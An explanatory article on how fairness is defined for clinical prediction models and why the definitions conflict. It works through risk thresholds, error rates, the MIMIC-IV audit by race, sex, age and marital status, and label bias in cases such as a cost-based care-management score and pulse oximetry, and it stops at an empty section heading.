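# Fairness definitions for clinical prediction models across race, sex, age and marital status, and why they conflict

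## Risk scores, thresholds and the ways a prediction can be wrong

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the chance that the patient has or will develop a condition. Doctors and health systems use these estimates to decide whom to test and treat, and who gets scarce care. A model may serve some groups of patients worse than others, and there is a growing literature on what it would mean for a model to treat them fairly. These groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or marital status that should not put a patient at an unjust disadvantage.

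*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 distinct fairness metrics in literature from 2014 to 2024, only 19 of them defined specifically for health care. Most of the 63 are based on a small number of ideas, some of which contradict each other. The contradictions are easier to follow with a few standard measures of how well a prediction works.

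### From a score to a decision

Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a condition is present now, and prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen within a set period, often ten years. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the 2024 guideline on reporting such models, covers both kinds, whether they use classical regression or machine learning. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) even counts a simple age limit for mammography as an algorithm, because such a rule can suit one group better than another. In its American example, screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black patients than for white patients to reach a similar detection rate.

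The model's output is a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 or the equivalent percentage. Paulus and Kent (2020) explain in *Predictably unequal* that the score is an estimate of how often the outcome occurred among other people who resembled the patient in a chosen set of features, rather than a measurement of the patient, like a cholesterol level. The same patient gets a different score, often a very different one, if the model uses different features. Using a risk score therefore always means judging a person by a group, which Paulus and Kent point out is something prejudice also involves.

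To act on a risk score, somebody has to set a threshold, the score at or above which the model flags a patient for a test, treatment or service. The 2026 American cholesterol guideline sets several, using the PREVENT equations to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart attack and stroke, over the next ten years. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs at a risk of 5% or more, describes them as reasonable between 3% and 5% after a discussion with the patient, and recommends a high-intensity statin from 10%. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that 41% of untreated American adults without cardiovascular disease now qualify for statin consideration, compared with 26% under the 2018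 guideline. This increase of nearly 25 million people comes from changes to the calculator and the rules for using it, not from changes in people's health. The largest part comes from a new rule for adults aged 30 to 59 whose thirty-year risk is high although their short-term risk is low.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that a threshold should follow from the medical consequences of the decision and never from a statistical optimum. Suppose that treating a patient who has the condition brings a benefit $B$, and treating a patient who does not have it does a harm $H$. For a patient with risk $p$, treatment does more good than harm on average when $pB > (1-p)H$. The two sides balance at the threshold $t$ for which

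$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{H}{B}.$$

Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual threshold is 10%. Since 0.1/0.9 is 1/9, a surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40%. The lower figure accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer and the higher one accepts one and a half. This is a large disagreement about values, and it exists before anyone has divided the patients into groups. (The same ratio of harm to benefit goes into net benefit, a measure of whether a model's decisions leave patients better off.)

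### The four outcomes of a decision

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four groups. A flagged patient who has the outcome is a true positive (TP), and a flagged patient who does not have it is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. An unflagged patient who has the outcome is a false negative (FN), or missed case, and an unflagged patient who does not have it is a true negative (TN). Chakradeo and colleagues note that false alarms from a diabetes model use up resources and may lead clinicians to ignore real warnings. When the model misses a case, the patient goes without preventive care.

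Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX to data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 a benign one. These four counts are enough to calculate most of the basic measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
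|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all patients who have the outcome | (TP + FN) / all | 434/894 = 49% |
| Flagging rate | Share of all patients whom the model flags | (TP + FP) / all | 578/894 = 65% |
| Sensitivity | Share flagged among patients with the outcome | TP / (TP + FN) | 414/434 = 95% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among patients without the outcome | FP / (FP + TN) | 164/460 = 36% |
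| Positive predictive value | Share with the outcome among flagged patients | TP / (TP + FP) | 414/578 = 72% |

Much of the argument about fairness depends on the denominators of these measures. Sensitivity is calculated among people who turned out to be ill, and the false positive rate among people who turned out to be well, so both depend on an outcome that nobody knows when the decision is made. Positive predictive value is calculated among the people the model flagged, which makes it the relevant figure for a woman who has just heard that the model puts her at high risk and wants to know how worried to be.

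All of these measures except the base rate shift with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the ill and also raises more false alarms. Two other measures use the scores themselves and need no threshold. The first is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one patient at random from those with the outcome and one from those without, and call their scores $S_1$ and $S_0$. Then

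$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0),$$

which is the probability that the ill patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. A useless model gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. ADNEX reached 0.91.

The second is calibration, the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. Write $Y = 1$ for a patient who has the outcome and $S$ for the score. A model is well calibrated if

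$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every score } s,$$

so that of the patients with a score of 20%, 20% have the outcome. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. AUROC depends only on the ranking of patients, so if somebody divided every ADNEX score by 100 it would stay at 0.91, although no woman could then reach the 10% threshold. The actual scores were also too low, if less dramatically: 23% more women had a malignant tumour than the scores implied.

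### One score, two groups

This invented example has two groups of 1,000 patients each. In Group A, 200 patients have or will have the outcome, compared with 300 in Group B. The model gives each patient a score of either 60% or 10% and flags everyone at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the outcome (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) |
| Patients at 60%, all flagged | 200, of whom 120 have the outcome | 400, of whom 240 have the outcome |
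| Patients at 10%, none flagged | 800, of whom 80 have the outcome | 600, of whom 60 have the outcome |
| True positives / false positives | 120 / 80 | 240 / 160 |
| False negatives / true negatives | 80 / 720 | 60 / 540 |
| Outcome rate at a score of 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome rate at a score of 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Flagging rate | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
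| False positive rate | 10% | 22.9% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 60%, exactly 60% have the outcome, and of those with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% do. Positive predictive value is also equal, because the model flags only the patients with a predicted risk of 60%. But it flags patients in Group B twice as often as patients in Group A. It finds 80% of the ill patients in B and 60% of those in A, and a healthy patient in B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm.

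These gaps arise because the two groups divide differently between the two scores, not because the score is distorted. In Group A, four fifths of patients score 10%, including 80 of the group's 200 ill patients, and the model misses all 80. A smaller share of Group B scores 10%, and the model misses 60 of its 300 ill patients. Healthy patients fare worse in Group B, where 160 of 700 score 60%, compared with 80 of 800 in Group A.

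Combining the groups gives a sensitivity of 72% (360 of 500) and a false positive rate of 16% (240 of 1,500). Neither figure is accurate for group A or group B. Matos and colleagues warn that average performance can mask such differences, a problem known as hidden stratification.

### Which difference is unfair?

The modern debate began with the same pattern in 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who had no new arrest within two years, the score had marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sells COMPAS replied that the score was right about equally often for both races, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016)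 then proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no score can meet both sides' standards when base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. They named medical testing as another field with this problem.

The *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* both published articles on the question soon after, in 2018, but Paulus and Kent still thought in 2020 that medical authors had given it little attention.

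People who call one row of the table unfair and people who defend the score have different kinds of equality in mind, which fall into roughly six families. The simplest is equality of inputs, which requires that the model never receive the patient's group. If the score in the example used only blood tests, it would meet this definition regardless of the results in the table.

Equality of selection, of errors and of meaning all compare rates between groups, but they count different patients. Equality of selection counts every patient. Its main form, demographic parity, requires the model to flag each group at the same rate, so flagging rates of 20% and 40% violate it. A perfect model would also violate it, because it would flag exactly the 200 patients in A and the 300 in B who have the outcome. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports that health researchers seldom use such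 measures because disease rates often differ between groups. Matos and colleagues see a place for them where the recorded outcomes are suspect, because the flagging rate is the only one of these rates that does not depend on those outcomes.

Equality of errors compares ill patients in one group with ill patients in the other, and healthy patients with healthy patients. Equal opportunity requires the model to have the same sensitivity in both groups, and equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate. The example fails both definitions. A patient in Group A whose illness the model missed could object that an ill patient in Group B had a better chance of detection.

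Equality of meaning compares patients with the same score or the same flag. Calibration within groups and predictive parity (equal positive predictive value) are both definitions of this kind, and the example satisfies both. They appeal to doctors because a score of 60% can be taken at face value for every patient. As Kleinberg and colleagues describe, if a score of 60% meant a true rate of 70% in one group and 50% in the other, its users would have an incentive to treat patients with equal scores differently because of their group.

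So critics and defenders of this score can both quote the table correctly. They disagree about which patients to compare, and more data on A and B would not resolve that.

The table's group totals cannot show whether a model satisfies the other two families of definitions. Equality of treatment for similar patients concerns individuals, and requires that two people who are alike in the medically relevant respects get similar scores. Counterfactual fairness, a related definition, requires that a patient's prediction would be the same if the patient had belonged to another group, taking into account everything else that would have changed as a result. Checking either one first requires deciding which respects are relevant, or how belonging to a group affects everything else in the record. Only two of the 63 measures that Matos and colleagues collected concern individuals, though they excluded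 measures that require counterfactual predictions.

Equality of benefit depends on what the flag leads to. If it leads to a cheap, harmless scan that catches disease early, Group A is worse off, because 80 of its 200 ill patients miss the scan, compared with 60 of 300 in Group B. If it leads to major surgery, Group B has the stronger complaint, because 160 of its healthy people face an operation they do not need, twice as many as in Group A. Matos and colleagues found only one measure explicitly designed to capture such consequences, a version of net benefit calculated separately for each group. They also doubt that exact equality is the right target and would prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

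## What race, sex, age and marital status record in health data

In a real hospital, the patient, a relative or a clerk supplies the group entered in the patient's record, and the entry may be wrong, out of date or missing. The invented example had no such errors. Even a correct entry does not explain why outcomes differ between groups. The difference may come from physiology, social conditions or the care that patients received, and a model learns it in the same way whatever the cause.

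MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, shows how much can depend on these entries. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to audit models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, counts the deaths in each recorded group, and the death rates below are calculated from those counts.

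| Recorded entry | Intensive-care stays | Deaths in hospital | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29,334 | 1,924 | 6.6% |
| Black/African American | 3,942 | 234 | 5.9% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 1,512 | 80 | 5.3% |
| Asian | 1,251 | 104 | 8.3% |
| Other race | 2,046 | 132 | 6.5% |
| Race unknown or not obtained | 4,852 | 712 | 14.7% |
| Female | 18,946 | 1,503 | 7.9% |
| Male | 24,059 | 1,685 | 7.0% |
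| Married | 19,868 | 1,280 | 6.4% |
| Single | 11,410 | 626 | 5.5% |
| Divorced | 3,033 | 178 | 5.9% |
| Widowed | 5,493 | 544 | 9.9% |
| Marital status missing | 3,201 | 560 | 17.5% |
| All patients | 43,005 | 3,188 | 7.4% |

(The table omits 68 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, two of whom died.)

Patients with missing entries have the highest death rates. Many of them probably arrived too ill to answer questions and died before a relative could answer for them. Meng and colleagues followed the common practice of dropping patients with unclear attributes from their fairness analysis. Patients without a usable race entry account for 11% of the stays but 22% of the deaths, so the comparison between races leaves out many of the sickest people. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026), a later study of death within 30 days in the same database, kept such patients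 in a group labelled "Other or Unknown", which had the largest calibration gap of any race group, about three percentage points.

### Race

Race is a social category, and hospitals record it coarsely and often wrongly. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the race that 4,333 parents in Michigan gave for their child with the race in the child's medical record. The three health systems offered 6, 17 and 49 racial categories. The share of records that exactly matched the parent's answer ranged from 41% to 78% across the systems. After the researchers merged the categories into five or six broad groups, it ranged from 79% to 88%. Between 2% and 10% of records listed no race.

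The records missed Black children more often than they wrongly listed a child as Black. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time, but the records identified only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents described them as Black. In one system, parents described 51 children as Middle Eastern or North African, and the record matched for 8 of them and listed 33 as white. Freed and colleagues note that staff may feel uncomfortable asking about race and enter their best guess instead. Adult records have a similar problem. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (2026) cites a comparison with patients' own reports, in which records correctly identified 71% of Black patients and 84% of Hispanic patients. Records are least accurate for children of more than one race. In *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race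 and Ethnicity* (2023), a study of 206 children in an emergency department, the record was wrong for all 15 non-Hispanic multiracial children.

These mistakes can create an apparent disparity or hide a real one. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* (2023) reports that misrecorded race in Florida's hospital discharge data made severe illness in childbirth look more common among American Indian and Alaska Native women than it was. Within individual hospitals, the errors appeared to make it look less common than it was, especially among Hispanic women.

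Researchers then make their own choices about how to classify race. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, cite a survey that found 14 different racial classifications, none of which matched the US Census, in 60 papers from a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. They also cite evidence that a small change in the definitions can double a measured disparity.

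Race is too loosely defined to be a good proxy for a biological trait. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), on treatment for opioid addiction, warns that fitting a separate model to each race can reinforce the false belief that disparities are biological when their causes are structural. Where race predicts an outcome, it is usually better to look first for an explanation in income, neighbourhood, earlier illness and access to care.

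### Sex and age

The sex field in MIMIC-IV has two values, F and M, and is filled in for all 43,005 patients. Meng and colleagues call it gender, while *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026), which uses the same field in a study of how long patients stay in intensive care, calls it biological sex. A single letter cannot distinguish anatomy from hormone levels, legal documents or identity. These agree for most patients but may differ for a transgender patient. A model that uses the letter to interpret that patient's haemoglobin test may then apply the wrong normal range, because the range differs between women and men.

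Sometimes sex is the only attribute that researchers can check. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) describes a heart-risk model built on Jordanian records, which contain neither ethnicity nor socioeconomic status. At a single threshold, the model flagged 90% of the men who had the outcome and 76% of the women who did. Among people without the outcome, it flagged 51% of men and 20% of women. The model therefore flags men more readily, but the reason could be physiology, smoking, or differences in which men and women see a doctor and get a diagnosis.

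Age is probably the most reliable of the four entries, and it has the most direct effect on risk. In MIMIC-IV, the median age was 74 for patients who died and 67 for those who survived. Meng and colleagues argue that a score that ignored age would overestimate a young patient's risk of dying and could encourage unnecessary treatment. So a model should give a man of 85 a higher score than a man of 40. But doctors may offer the very old less aggressive treatment, and some patients decline it, so the link between age and death may reflect treatment decisions as well as frailty.

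### Marital status

Marital status is a legal fact, so any link between it and health must come from other factors. A spouse may notice a symptom early, drive the patient to appointments or bring in a second income. Healthier and richer people may also be more likely to marry and stay married, in which case marriage would be a sign of good prospects rather than their cause. Marital status can change overnight, and the entry doesn't distinguish a woman widowed a month ago from one widowed twenty years ago.

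*The impact of marital status on gastric cancer-related prognosis* (2026) helps separate these explanations by comparing survival among about 39,000 patients with stomach cancer. After adjustment for other factors, the rate of death from the cancer was 20% higher for single patients than for married ones, 17% higher for the divorced and 13% higher for the widowed. Unmarried patients who lived with a partner did about as well as married patients, with a rate 1% lower. The authors take this as a sign that a supportive partner matters and legal status does not.

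That is plausible, but this last group had only 276 patients. The 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from 17% lower than married patients' rate to 18% higher, so they could be as badly off as the widowed. The result also doesn't rule out selection, because good health may help people find a partner, just as it may help them find a spouse.

In the intensive-care data, single patients died less often than married ones (5.5% against 6.4%), which seems to contradict the cancer study. This is probably because single patients are younger on average. Widowed patients are older, and the rates are not adjusted for age, so differences by marital status largely reflect differences in age. Meng and colleagues also merged divorced and widowed patients into one group with a death rate of 8.5%, which overstates the rate for divorced patients (5.9%) and understates it for widowed patients (9.9%).

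Researchers disagree about how to classify marital status. Meng and colleagues treat it as a protected attribute, although the models they audited also used it as an input. *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025), which predicts whether patients will complete addiction treatment, groups it with socioeconomic variables such as education and employment, and checks fairness by race and gender instead. Both choices are defensible, but how the score is used matters more. If a model for hospital readmission or suicide risk gives unmarried patients higher scores, and high scores lead to home visits or a call from a nurse, using marital status benefits people who may have less help at home. If a transplant assessment counted the lack of a spouse as a lack of support, the same statistical pattern could prevent a patient from getting an organ, even if a devoted sister lived next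 door. In both cases it would be better to ask directly who can help the patient at home.

### The audit of MIMIC-IV

Meng and colleagues started from patients' first stays in intensive care between 2008 and 2019, kept those that lasted between 12 hours and 10 days, and ended up with 43,005. They divided the patients by five attributes into 16 groups:

- ethnicity: Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and other
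- gender: female and male
- marital status: married, single, and divorced or widowed
- age: under 55, 55 to 67, 67 to 78, and 78 or over
- insurance: public and private.

They first compared how often and for how long patients received five kinds of breathing support, from simple oxygen to invasive ventilation. On average, Black patients received it less often and for less time, as did single patients compared with married ones. The 2021 version of the paper reported the same gap for Hispanic patients, but the published version mentions only Black patients in this passage.

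The paper acknowledges that "numerous hidden confounders" affect these comparisons and that they cannot distinguish discrimination from other causes. Its results suggest that age is one confounder for marital status. Older patients received more breathing support, so if single patients are younger, they would receive less of it even from doctors who never looked at the marital status field.

Differences in who is admitted to intensive care may explain part of the racial gap in ventilation. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) uses MIMIC data to estimate how high a patient's risk of death had to be before doctors admitted the patient to intensive care. The estimate is 3.9% for Black patients, 4.7% for white patients and 6.4% for Asian patients. If these estimates are right, the Black patients in intensive care included more people at fairly low risk, who would need a ventilator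 less often. The gap in ventilation would then be weaker evidence of unequal treatment, but it would still be unclear why Asian patients had to be so much sicker to be admitted. The groups also differed at the earlier stage of hospital admission, where the hospital admitted 54% of the white patients in these data but only 36% to 40% of the Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

In the second part of the audit, on prediction, Meng and colleagues trained five neural networks on 164 features from the first 24 hours of each stay and calculated the AUROC for every group. The best model reached 0.955 overall and 0.918 in its worst group, and the weakest reached 0.900 and 0.832. Differences between groups were at most 0.08, and they judged the models fair in general. They were less satisfied with the results for patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer, where the largest difference was 0.11.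 Among these patients, the weakest model's AUROC fell to 0.546 in the smallest group, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, although that group probably had only a few dozen patients in the test data.

The audit's best-known result is a correlation of −0.92 between a group's death rate and its AUROC. The models tended to rank patients by risk less accurately in groups with higher death rates. Group size made little difference, so a shortage of data on minorities does not seem to be the main problem here. Each patient belongs to five of the 16 groups, so the groups are not independent observations and the reported p-value (below 0.00001) overstates the evidence.

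Age probably explains much of the pattern. The models did best for patients under 55, few of whom die, and those who do may stand out clearly from the rest. Among patients over 78, many are frail and have several illnesses, so it is harder to tell who will survive. Newer work fits this explanation. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, the AUROC was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or over, 17% of whom died. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models* (2025) found something similar for a model that predicts unplanned returns to an emergency department. Its accuracy was 84% for patients aged 18 to 40, of whom 6.5% returned, and 66% for those over 65, of whom 27% did. A group of widowed patients would therefore tend to have a low AUROC even if widowhood had no effect on health or care. (AUROC also has weaknesses of its own as a measure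 of fairness.)

The audit is now more than four years old, and newer audits that use MIMIC-IV tend to leave out marital status. *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients* (2025) also examines breathing support, using race, age, gender and eight measures of the patient's neighbourhood, such as employment and reliance on food stamps. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compares groups by ethnicity, gender and insurance. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 fairness studies across health care from 2020 to 2024 and found that 49 used sex, 47 race or ethnicity, 26 age and only 2 marital status.

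### Which attributes the law protects

Meng and colleagues took their list of protected attributes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law that governs lending, not hospitals. It covers marital status, presumably because banks used to refuse credit to women without a husband's signature. The main American law on discrimination in health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which applies to health programmes that receive federal money. It covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists marriage and civil partnership as a protected characteristic, but excludes it from the part on services, which includes health care.

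| | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US lending) | Section 1557 (US health care) | Equality Act 2010 (British services) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Adults only |
| Marital status | Yes | No | No |

Whether the law protects marital status depends on the country and the service, so Mahamadou and colleagues are too quick to count it among legally protected attributes. Some American states, including California, protect it in businesses open to the public. A hospital that treated married women differently from married men would also be discriminating by sex, which both health-care laws forbid. Other countries need different lists of attributes, and Mahamadou and colleagues give caste in South Asia as an example.

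*Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (2025), a study of tools that detect a rare heart disease, notes that an institution can choose its protected attributes based on its own values as well as the law. A hospital concerned about patients who live alone could check its models by marital status even if no law requires it, though asking patients who they live with would identify this group better.

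### Which differences need explaining

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) argues that differences in performance between any groups of patients deserve ethical attention, including groups that are not socially disadvantaged, but that some differences matter more than others. How much justification a difference needs depends on the attribute. A higher predicted risk of death for older patients needs little, but a decision to withhold treatment from them needs more. A gap by marital status means little until someone compares patients of the same age. A gap by sex may have a physiological cause, but anyone who relies on that explanation should be able to name the cause. Biology is a poor default explanation for a gap by race, and there is a long record of unequal care, so the burden of proof should fall on those who say the gap is not unfair. The lower rate of ventilation for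 Black patients in Boston is a good reason to investigate, but it does not yet establish unfair treatment, because nobody has shown that it persists among patients who were equally ill.

Similar outcome rates in two groups may also need explaining. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) compares 38,736 Indigenous patients in Australian and New Zealand intensive care with almost a million others. The death rates are close, at 7.9% and 7.5%, so comparing only those rates would reveal little wrong. But the median age was 51 for Indigenous patients and 67 for the others, which means Indigenous patients were dying about as often as a group 16 years older. Comparing patients who were equally ill on arrival would not necessarily reveal the problem either, since the two groups had almost the same average severity scores. The disparity lies in how Indigenous patients came to be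 so ill at that age, most of which happened before their intensive-care records began.

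## How flawed records turn into unequal predictions

A clinical prediction model learns from features, which are the facts it predicts from, and a label, which is the outcome it learns to predict. Both come from patients' records, and either can be less accurate for one group than for another. If a feature is wrong, other features may make up for it, and comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal the error. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome misstates the real outcome more for one group than for another. It is harder to catch because developers usually test a model on the same kind of label they trained it on, so the test contains the same mistake.

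### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of label bias is a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. Their makers rarely let outsiders examine them, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analysed the inputs, scores and later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

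The score used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the next year, on the assumption that expensive patients are the ones who need help. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

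The score predicted cost similarly well for both groups. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed it. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons are problems with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

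A simulation estimated how many Black patients the programme had missed by replacing white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next patients in line were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model probably couldn't raise the share that far, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't known in advance, and never brought in a sick white patient from below the threshold.

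Three new models, trained in the same way but on different labels, give a more realistic estimate. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
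| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients then accounted for less of the total cost, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. Avoidable cost looks like a reasonable compromise as a label, since these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores.

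The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the predictors or the training method. One would expect some improvement, because the count of chronic conditions overlaps with the new label. The count also depends on diagnoses, so patients with undiagnosed conditions look healthier than they are.

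### Pain that the standard grade missed

A different label can also reveal illness that the usual measure misses. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a study of knee arthritis by Pierson and colleagues. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. The extra pain could come from stress or hard physical work, or the X-ray grade could be missing part of the illness. Radiologists grade the X-rays on a scale developed decades ago in a white British population, and a model trained to copy their grades would also miss anything the scale misses.

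Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported. In 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training, the radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's score for 43%. So a good part of Black patients' extra pain seems to have a cause inside the knee. If a knee replacement required both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify under the radiologists' grade and 22% under the network's score.

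Using reported pain as the label revealed needs that using cost had hidden, probably because patients report their own pain, while cost reflects what the health system did for them. More than half of the gap remains unexplained, and nobody knows which features of the image the network uses. Grote and Keeling also raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that the network is less accurate for white patients. They would accept such a network as long as the doctors who used it reached fair diagnoses.

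### Oxygen readings on darker skin

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through a fingertip, and it tends to read too high on darker skin. Testing blood from an artery is more accurate. Hidden hypoxaemia is a dangerously low oxygen level, usually below 88% in arterial blood, in a patient whose oximeter reading looks acceptable. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (2021), which covers 87,971 patients, found that the oximeter's accuracy differed between racial groups and that hidden hypoxaemia was associated with organ dysfunction and death.

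A small difference in average measurement error can matter a great deal near a threshold. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (2022) reported that oximeters overstated oxygen saturation by an average of 4.3 percentage points in Black children and 3.5 in white children, but hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for white children.

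A model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate may use the oximeter reading as a feature. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* (2023) reviews a hospital study in which 7.6% of Black patients and 4.7% of white patients with a reading between 92% and 95% had hidden hypoxaemia. The model treats a reading of 93% the same way for a Black patient and a white patient, although the Black patient is more likely to have hidden hypoxaemia. A developer could add race to the model to correct the average error, but race is only a rough guide to skin colour. A fixed correction also cannot make imprecise readings more precise, and *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022), a study of American veterans, found both worse precision and a larger average error in Black patients.

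Oximeter readings sometimes help determine the label a model is trained to predict. Doctors often use them in sleep studies to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring based on oxygen detected about 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow in Black participants than in white ones. A model trained on the resulting diagnoses would underestimate the disease in Black patients, yet look accurate when tested against those same diagnoses.

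The extent of the harm caused by faulty readings is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, found that hidden hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence on unequal clinical consequences is insufficient for firm conclusions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed new recommendations for testing oximeters in January 2025. They were still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page.

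### Illness that no doctor has diagnosed

Health records list diagnoses, and a missing diagnosis can mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody looked. A model usually treats both as the absence of disease. Paulus and Kent give the example of a model that decides whom to screen for cancer. People in affluent areas have more tests, so doctors find more of their thyroid and breast cancers, including some that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The model learns that people like them have a high risk and recommends more screening for them, which finds still more cancer. People in poorer areas get fewer tests, and their records continue to suggest that they need few. (Models that read chest X-rays may add to the problem if they miss disease more often in groups that already get less care.)

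Even for a common disease, the label depends heavily on how researchers define a case. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, tried three definitions of type 2 diabetes on records from a Florida-based network. The first relied on diagnosis codes, the second added a prescription for a diabetes drug, and the third added a high blood-sugar result. Of the 34,130 patients who met at least one definition, only 802 met all three. Hispanic patients made up 16.3% of the cases under the prescription definition and 11.6% under the blood-test definition. All three definitions require a diagnosis code, so they miss people with undiagnosed diabetes.

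### Records scattered across clinics

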